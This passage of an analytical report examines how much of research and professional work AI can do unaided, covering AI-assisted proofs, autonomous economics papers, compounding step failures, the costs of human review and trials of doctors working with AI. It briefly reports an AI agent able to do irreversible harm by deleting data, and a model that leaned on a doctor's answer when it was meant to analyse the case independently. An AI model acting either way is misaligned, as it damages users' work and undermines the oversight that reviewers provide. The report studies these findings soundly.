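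2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure of ten. But estimates like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and METR's own research showed that people are bad at judging such speed-ups. Cotra's figure also depends on the simplifying assumptions in the second step, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

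Even a tenfold speed-up would be uplift, not automation. If researchers worked ten times as fast, the steps they still did at the old pace could have taken at most a tenth of their time before, but they might be unable to hand over that tenth. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before METR had the fuller internal evidence, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

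A small METR pilot shows the same thing on one task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on making a training script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, but a person was still involved in every run in the comparison.

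*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose which experiment to run next, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or an expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them all so that programming skill would not affect the result. The comparison used the best attempt at each task from 24 recruited experts, and Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

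That is strong evidence against the idea that all research judgement is beyond AI, since the comparison was with the best expert. But someone has to define what counts as progress on each task before efficiency can be calculated. Opus 5.5 was better than at least these experts at finding a way to reach a given goal. The comparison didn't test whether it would have chosen a worthwhile goal, and METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing that.

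### Proofs that a computer checks

AI has achieved the most with the least human help in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So for most problems, nobody suggested an approach or sent back a draft.

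People still collected the problems and decided what to publish. The 372 are about 9% of the problems the model received. That would be a low automation rate for an office job, but these were research problems, and a failed attempt uses only one prompt. The main work is finding the good results among thousands of attempts.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, involved more human help. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November that the company's AI, Claude, had found. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

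Claude had human help, and the size of that contribution is unknown. Measuring it would require testing how far Claude gets on the same problem without Alpöge, starting from what mathematicians knew before November. Alpöge's account suggests that the guidance mattered most early on, when there were many possible approaches and little sign of which would work. The October manuscripts show that a model can sometimes choose an approach alone, but not that it could have done so for this problem.

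Both results needed checking, and a computer did much of it. Lean is a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. A mathematician can therefore accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI.

Alpöge and Claude's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

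People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions mean what mathematicians mean by them, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. For a famous conjecture, this only takes a close reading of a few definitions. People also have to work out why the proof works and what else follows from it, which the kernel doesn't show. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared within days, and checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed that one too.

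Only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People had to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that human readers can miss but a proof checker rejects.

### Economics papers with nobody in the loop

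Economics has no equivalent of Lean. In the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project, language models choose a policy question, design a study, collect and analyse the data, and write the paper without human help. An AI judge then compares these papers in pairs with published papers written by people, and the human papers win 82.9% of the time.

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to find out whether the ideas or the execution were to blame by comparing 912 APE papers with 41 human papers from two leading journals. To score each idea separately from its execution, Li had a model condense the paper's question and approach into 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two more models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was "exceptional". To score execution, another model read the full paper and graded it from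 1 to 5 on criteria such as data quality, statistical method and clarity.

| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the idea is exceptional | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Average execution score, out of 5 | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |

Li attributes about 71% of the overall gap in quality to ideas and 29% to execution. This split matches the sizes of the two gaps, since the idea gap of 2.23 is 71% of their sum. Only seven AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both measures. If idea quality and execution quality were unrelated, about a quarter of the human papers would beat both medians.

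The 71% is less reliable than it looks. AI models produced every score, with no human referees. The models that judged ideas were trained on where papers were published, so they may partly reward ideas that sound like they belong in a top journal. The comparison is also uneven, because editors had selected the human papers, while the AI papers were everything the project produced. A fairer test would compare the human papers with the few dozen AI papers that economists judged best.

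The scaffold may also explain part of the weakness in ideas. APE's software looks for sudden changes in policy, so its designers had narrowed the range of questions before any model chose one. Such changes suit difference-in-differences, a method that compares how outcomes change in places affected by a policy and in places that are not. This was the main method in 74% of the AI papers, compared with 24% of the human papers.

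Even so, the gap in execution scores varied by task. Li found no significant difference on robustness checks, in which a researcher reruns the analysis under other assumptions to see whether the result holds. The largest gap, 1.43 standard deviations, was in explaining why an effect occurs. A model can rerun an analysis by following existing examples, but an explanation has to fit the particular case, and no routine test shows whether it is right.

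### Clear goals, fast feedback and cheap checking

Most of the successes are on tasks with a clear goal, where a program can check quickly and with little compute whether the system has reached it. For example, a program can measure whether a script runs faster, and the Lean kernel can check a proof. These checks help during the work, because an agent can try again until it passes, and they also help in training. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

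The pattern has exceptions. At OpenAI, agents had a lower success rate on code for serving models than on monitoring training runs. This is surprising because a program can measure whether serving code's output is right and how fast it arrives, whereas monitoring can involve deciding whether an odd-looking curve is a real problem. Perhaps researchers delegate only the hardest serving code, or perhaps the code has to fit a large existing system in ways that a quick test won't catch.

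Agents still fail most Remote Labor Index projects, even though a person can judge one in minutes, partly because the agents can't reliably check their own work. Quick checks seem to matter mainly when the agent can run them repeatedly as it works.

Fast feedback may be less necessary than it first appears. Lean can immediately confirm that an intermediate result is proved, but not that it will help in the final proof. A model may have to follow an approach for a long time with no indication of whether it will work. OpenAI's model still made progress on hundreds of problems under these conditions.

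It is also hard to tell which of the remaining human jobs AI can't do and which ones people haven't handed over. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents at the company wrote between January and August. People there still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents might plan badly if researchers asked them for plans, but we can't tell from usage figures, which mostly record what researchers asked for. OpenAI would also have reason to keep release decisions with people even if an agent made them well.

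## Why can one weak step keep a person in the whole job?

A mixed task fails if any essential step fails, so a system that does nearly everything well can still fail half its jobs because of one step it does badly. An employer may pay a person to catch those failures, depending on what the person costs and how much damage a failure would do.

### How success rates multiply

Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happens in the others, and that nobody repairs errors. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

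*p*ⁿ

If a job has ten steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Success rates multiply in the same way when they differ from step to step. A job with nine steps at 99% and one at 50% succeeds about 46% of the time. A model that did the nine strong steps perfectly would raise that only to 50%. But if a person took over the weak step and got it right 99% of the time, the job would succeed about 90% of the time. In the floor-plan job, the weak step might be deciding which measurement to trust when the scan and the photographs disagree.

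*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own difficulty *d* and writes its success rate as *α*ᵈ, where *α* is the general quality of the AI. Multiplying the steps' success rates adds their difficulties, so a job's chance of success depends on its total difficulty, not on how many steps it has or how long it takes a person. A job with twenty easy steps can be more likely to succeed than a job with three steps if one of the three is hard.

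### When the formula is too pessimistic

Agents can often recover from errors. Suppose an agent notices 80% of its mistakes and can retry each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and a ten-step job succeeds 89% of the time instead of 60%.

Errors can also have a common cause. An agent that misreads the scale of a drawing will get the walls, the furniture and the bathroom model all wrong. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the job succeeds 95% of the time.

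The data on longer tasks don't always fit the formula either. If a system succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, and a ten-hour task is like ten of these in a row, it should succeed on only 0.6% of ten-hour tasks. But the trend that Mertens and colleagues fitted to text-based work gives about 53%, and success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with length. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, found that models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, as expected. An hour of human work is evidently a poor unit for counting steps, so the formula is more useful for showing how much one weak step matters than for predicting success from a project's length.

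### Why the last human step can become more valuable

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a production function, a formula relating what goes into production to the value that comes out, in which quality multiplies. Kremer named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simplified form,

value = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is the value of a perfect result and each *q* is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. It resembles the reliability formula, but a step no longer has to succeed or fail outright. A dull render of an accurate floor plan takes away some of the job's value, and the same dullness takes away more when everything else is excellent.

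Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this in *O-Ring Automation* to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several steps. When a machine takes over some steps, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

In an invented example, a job has ten steps and a perfect result is worth $1,000. A professional who divides the day among all ten does each at a quality of 0.9, so the result is worth $349. AI then takes over nine steps at a quality of 0.99. Even if the professional does the remaining step no better than before, the result is worth $822. With the whole day for that step, the professional might reach 0.98, which would raise the value to $895.

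The professional's skill at that step also matters more. Before the automation, raising its quality by one point, say from 0.90 to 0.91, added $3.87 to the value of the job. Now it adds $9.14, because the other nine steps are done better and less of the improvement is lost. This increase depends on the AI doing those nine steps well. If its quality on them were only 0.8, the same point would add just $1.34.

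This is one way to understand Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy. But the lawyer's remaining work can become more valuable while the number of lawyers falls. Gans argues that employment depends partly on whether lower prices and better service attract enough new clients. The effect on wages is also harder to predict if full automation becomes a credible alternative.

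Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up the risk to each task separately. Averaging success rates across steps is misleading for the same reason. If AI succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine steps and 50% of the time on one other, the average is 94%, but AI fails at the whole job more often than it succeeds.

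### Why the person may keep more than the weak step

Someone hired only for the weak step still has to find out what has already happened on the job. If a scan and a photograph don't match, for example, then to decide which is right they have to open both, learn what the client wants and see which walls depend on the answer. That is a good part of the reading for the whole job.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans models the trade-off in dividing a job between workers. Giving every step to one expert wastes expensive time on the easy ones, while splitting the steps up makes each new worker reconstruct the earlier work. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but it can keep the steps together when operating the machine requires context the job's holder already has.

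Demirer and colleagues show that the person may instead give up the weak step and keep only the checking. They let AI carry out several consecutive steps, with a worker checking only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. In one of their examples, the costs are in units of the worker's time, which can be read as minutes:

| Step | Doing it by hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
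|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to the person. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, but getting an acceptable result from AI would take 3.5/0.3, or nearly 12 minutes. Only the third is faster with AI, at 4/0.9, or 4.4 minutes. This split takes 35.4 minutes in total.

If the AI does all three steps, an attempt succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26% of the time, so a good result takes an average of 3.9 attempts. Each attempt takes the worker 4 minutes to prompt the AI and check the last step, for a total of 15.6 minutes. This arrangement takes the least of the worker's time even though the AI gets one step wrong 70% of the time, because handing that step to a person would mean stopping the chain.

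This saving depends on each retry having a fresh chance of success. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon, and retrying won't fix a step like that. The saving also requires that a check of the final output reveal earlier errors. An absurd final total can reveal a wrong figure, but an attractive render can hide a misplaced wall. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but argue that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking takes less work than doing the added step separately.

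The order of the steps matters too. In another example from the paper, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. When the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other instead, AI can do both with a single check, and the job takes about 24 minutes.

How people use AI is consistent with this. Demirer and colleagues combined data on the use of Anthropic's models with lists of occupational tasks, and found that AI was more likely to do a given kind of step where it also did the neighbouring ones. They relied on a language model to put the occupational tasks in order, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. Chaining may not be the whole explanation, because neighbouring steps might also share other features that make them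 easy to hand over, such as using the same software.

### Checking as the scarce input

Someone has to check the result in all these arrangements, and that takes time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on how much useful work AI can do. They compare two costs for every task.

The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on the expert's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show. A programmer may see an error from the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experienced experts can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait, but they charge more.

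These costs divide work into four kinds:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | Firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| Hard to automate | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others struggle to judge it |

Catalini and colleagues expect the top right box to grow, because computing power expands faster than the supply of expert time. They also think fewer people will become expert enough to check AI's work, since junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work and will get less of that practice if AI does it. The corrections that today's experts make also become training data for the systems they supervise.

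The argument is theoretical, and part of its conclusion follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes mechanical, as when a program runs a test on new code. Verification then includes only the checks that still take human judgement, so it is bound to look like the part that machines can't speed up. In mathematics, Lean has already turned most of the checking of some very long proofs into computation. How scarce human checking becomes in other fields depends on how many of their checks can also become mechanical.

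Having one AI check another can save expert time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so the checker accepts the errors the first system tends to make. They assume this effect is large and do not estimate it, though AI checkers can be too lenient, as when the automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did.

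### What reviewing costs in practice

GDPval provides real figures for the time and money that checking takes. Its full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, slide decks, audio and engineering designs. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled AI and human deliverables. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time.

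OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives much higher figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Scores on later variants of the test are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version and reports Elo ratings, which rank models against one another but don't measure how many tasks a model could do as well as a human expert. In September, GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would win roughly 44% of their comparisons. It also took about half as many turns per task.

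GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index to a similar standard. One reason for the gap is that GDPval leaves out work that needs specialised company software, much unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Its prompts also supply the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Employers who give similarly incomplete instructions are likely to see lower success rates than those in the table.

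Even with full instructions, someone has to check which deliverables are good. Patwardhan and colleagues compared doing the work by hand with a procedure in which an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the whole task if the result isn't good enough. This is the same calculation as for the $200 job earlier, but with figures from real tasks. On average, the work took 404 minutes and cost $361 by hand, while the review took 109 minutes and cost $86.

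The expert took 90 times as long as GPT-5 and cost 474 times as much, if nobody checked the model's work. But GPT-5 succeeded only 39% of the time. Including the review and the failures, the procedure took about 360 minutes and cost about $307, while working by hand took 1.12 times as long and cost 1.18 times as much. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the procedure was slower than working by hand.

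Replacing GPT-5's success rate with GPT-5.5's 84.9%, and changing nothing else, cuts the expected time to about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as working by hand. Review then takes up 62% of that time, up from 30% with GPT-5. Even a perfect model would make the procedure only 3.6 times as fast as working by hand if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. This supports Catalini and colleagues' argument that checking makes up most of the remaining cost as AI improves.

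The calculation probably overstates how long it takes to review and fix the model's work. The 109 minutes come from graders who were seeing the task for the first time, and someone who had set the task would need less. The calculation also assumes that the expert redoes every failed task from scratch. Experts most often rated GPT-5's failures as acceptable but worse than the human version, so a small repair would often be enough.

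*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the recorded times of experts who did the same 220 tasks with and without AI. Those using AI took about 23% less time on average, including the time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They were about 1.3 times as fast, which is far closer to the speedup from the procedure with GPT-5 than to the 90-fold figure.

The AI also had a harder time matching experts who used it. Working alone, the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat their deliverables only about half as often as it did those of unaided experts. An AI judge made these comparisons and agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 they checked, so the exact ratio is uncertain. When GLM 5.2 matched an assisted expert's work, it took about 84% less time. Keeping a person on those tasks was expensive, but to avoid that expense, an employer would have had to know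 in advance which tasks they were.

Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is about one in 50 of all tasks. For a firm deciding whether to keep a reviewer, those few tasks may matter more than all the time saved on the others.

### When a reviewer is worth paying for

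A simple rule combines success rates, costs and stakes. Let *s*_H and *s*_A be the chances that the job succeeds with a human reviewer and with AI alone, and let *c*_H and *c*_A be the total costs of the two arrangements. Let *V* be the value of a successful job and *L* the loss from a failed one, not counting the cost of the work.

1. With the reviewer, the expected profit is *s*_H*V* − (1 − *s*_H)*L* − *c*_H.
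2. With AI alone, it is *s*_A*V* − (1 − *s*_A)*L* − *c*_A.
3. The reviewer pays if the profit with the reviewer is larger. Moving the costs to one side gives

(*s*_H − *s*_A)(*V* + *L*) > *c*_H − *c*_A

The left side is the reviewer's benefit, since turning a failure into a success both gains *V* and avoids *L*. The right side is the reviewer's extra cost. UpBench, a test built on freelance jobs, uses a similar break-even rule.

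Suppose that a job is worth $500. With a reviewer, it succeeds 90% of the time and costs $100. AI alone costs $5 and succeeds 40% of the time, and a failure does no further damage. The reviewer's benefit is 0.5 × $500, or $250, against an extra cost of $95, so the reviewer stays. The other rows of the table change the AI, the stakes or the price:

| Situation | AI alone succeeds | Loss from a failure | Reviewer's benefit | Extra cost | Decision |
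|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 40% | $0 | $250 | $95 | Keep the reviewer |
| Better AI | 85% | $0 | $25 | $95 | Use AI alone |
| Better AI, high stakes | 85% | $2,000 | $125 | $95 | Keep the reviewer |
| Better AI, cheap reviewer | 85% | $0 | $25 | $20 | Keep the reviewer |

The AI is equally capable in the last three rows. In the first of them, the reviewer is not worth keeping. The reviewer becomes worth keeping when a failure costs $2,000, perhaps because a builder would knock a hole in the wrong wall. A reviewer who adds only $20 to the cost is worth keeping even when a failure does no further damage.

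Whether a person stays in the loop depends on stakes and prices as well as on the AI's capability. When failures do no further damage, the reviewer at the original price is no longer worth paying for once the AI succeeds more than 71% of the time. If a failure causes a $2,000 loss, that threshold rises to about 86%. A firm could therefore sensibly let an AI system with a 72% success rate work alone on one job and pay someone to supervise a system with an 85% success rate on another.

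Even a step that looks trivial can have high stakes. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that an agent can do irreversible harm with very little computation, by deleting data or writing the wrong record. The AI's low price doesn't justify skipping the human check on such a step.

The rule undervalues a reviewer who can stop bad work but can't fix it. If the reviewer in the high-stakes case stopped half of the remaining failures before they reached the client, those jobs would still earn nothing, but the firm would avoid another 0.05 × $2,000, or $100, in expected losses. But the rule also assumes a 90% success rate with a reviewer, which a tired or overconfident reviewer may not achieve.

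Firms also count only the losses they expect to bear. If a failure costs $2,000 but the firm pays only $500 of it, the firm could save money by removing the reviewer, even when keeping one would be better for everyone taken together. Catalini and colleagues see this danger in work that is cheap to automate but expensive to verify. AI may work unsupervised there because someone else pays for its mistakes rather than because it makes few of them.

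## What does the person add, and when does the person make things worse?

Those calculations are based on the assumption that a reviewer makes success more likely, but experimental results are mixed. Agents finish more freelance jobs after an expert comments on their first attempt, while doctors who use AI have repeatedly scored lower than AI alone.

### Freelance jobs before and after feedback

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, tested three agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork, which employs the researchers. They chose simple, well-defined, fixed-price jobs. Expert freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 criteria, and an agent counted as completing the job only if its work met every criterion they had labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, an expert marked its work against each criterion and explained what was wrong, and the agent then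 revised the work.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The rescue rate is the share of retried jobs that passed the second time. The agents did not retry every job they failed. Judging by its figures, Claude retried about four-fifths of its failed jobs. If it had retried them all with the same rescue rate, its completion rate would have risen to about 54%.

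Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than the experts' comments, because no agent got a second attempt without feedback, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 passed 19.6% of the jobs on its first attempt and 19.0% of the retried ones on its second. If its first failures had been due only to chance, it would have passed about as many of the retried jobs without comments. Chance probably doesn't explain all the failures, because agents tend to fail the harder jobs, and METR found that GPT-5 often fails the same task every time. The comments therefore probably helped, but the 14-point gain is better read as an upper limit on what they added than as an estimate.

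The agents also had the experts' criteria from the start, while a freelancer normally sees only the client's post. This probably raised the first-attempt scores and left the experts less to add. They mostly had to point out which criteria an agent had missed. The experts had written the criteria to be objective and to take at most a minute or two each to verify, so an AI critic might have done much of this checking. A client whose wishes were not already written down would have had more to tell the agent.

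The agents also had no web access, which makes it hard to find potential customers, and lead generation was the most common kind of sales and marketing job. Expert comments do little to make up for a missing tool. The minimal scaffold and the 2025 models limited the agents too. With better models and tools, more jobs would pass the first time, leaving fewer to rescue, but the remaining failures would be harder. The experts' contribution could therefore grow or shrink.

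Even for those models, the jobs were easier than the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where Gemini 2.5 Pro finished only two of 240. Yet about half of the jobs or more remained unfinished after feedback. Yi and colleagues gave Claude a third attempt and fitted a curve to its results, which levels off at 57%. The curve has three adjustable parameters and only three data points, so a good fit proves little. Some ceiling is still plausible because the experts could only comment. A person allowed to redraw the wall can finish a job that the agent would keep getting wrong however often someone explained the mistake.

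### Pairs that do worse than one partner alone

UpBench did not test the experts without the agent, so it can't show whether the two together did better than the expert would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

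The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, an employer who cared only about the measured result would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

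The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
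| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

AI gave people more uplift on the hotel reviews, but their involvement made the result worse than AI alone. A study that measured only uplift would have made the hotel reviews look like the better task for teamwork.

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI suggests the wrong species, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This hypothesis fits the results, but the analysis didn't test it.

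The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost ground on decisions, where they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but not on tasks that involved creating something (*g* = 0.19, based on only 34 results and not clearly different from zero). In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. In creative work, a person can come up with the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. Making a floor plan is closer to creative work, so the losses on decisions may not apply to it.

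Most of the systems in those experiments predate today's language models, and the result was already less clear in the later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

In October 2026, however, the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 puts the average pair at about the 36th percentile of the stronger partner's scores.

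Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest can show uplift but not what the person contributed. The papers vary enormously in their tasks and measures. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably under-represents the newest models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

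Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the idea of giving each the steps it does well, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the correlation.

### Why a better system is harder to improve on

A little arithmetic shows how a reviewer can help a weak system and harm a strong one. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is right. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *o* of the right ones by overruling them. Then

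assisted performance = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Subtracting *p*, the AI's score alone, gives

human contribution = (1 − *p*)*f* − *p* × *o*

Researchers call it *over-reliance* when a person accepts wrong output, which lowers *f*, and *under-reliance* when a person rejects right output, which raises *o*. Take an invented reviewer who corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils one right answer in twenty:

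| AI alone | With the reviewer | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | +17 points |
| 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The reviewer makes the results worse once the AI is right more than *f*/(*f* + *o*) of the time, which is about 91% here. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes helps only if they spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

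This treats all mistakes as equally bad. A reviewer who spoils several harmless answers but catches one dangerous one could still be worth having.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

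One possible reason the doctors used the model poorly is that they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several rounds. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later trials have mostly found that AI helps doctors and that doctors using it still do worse than the AI alone. A follow-up with 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, and doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 also took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

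*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same style of case and scoring as the 2024 trial but changed how doctors worked with the model. A customised GPT-4 gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the main results and 90% according to the abstract, and neither group of doctors working with it scored significantly lower. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from giving doctors a chatbot without a structured way to use it.

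The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. In the group where the doctor answered first, the model was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but Everett and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that it did not. An AI that relies on the doctor's opinion to form its own is less likely to catch the doctor's mistake.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recorded what happened to individual answers in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They recruited 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, for a set of difficult cases. Participants in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion, and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three diagnoses.

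| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of those answers and left the other 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 8%. The main problem in this trial was under-reliance on GPT-5. To benefit from a correct suggestion, participants had to recognise that it was correct.

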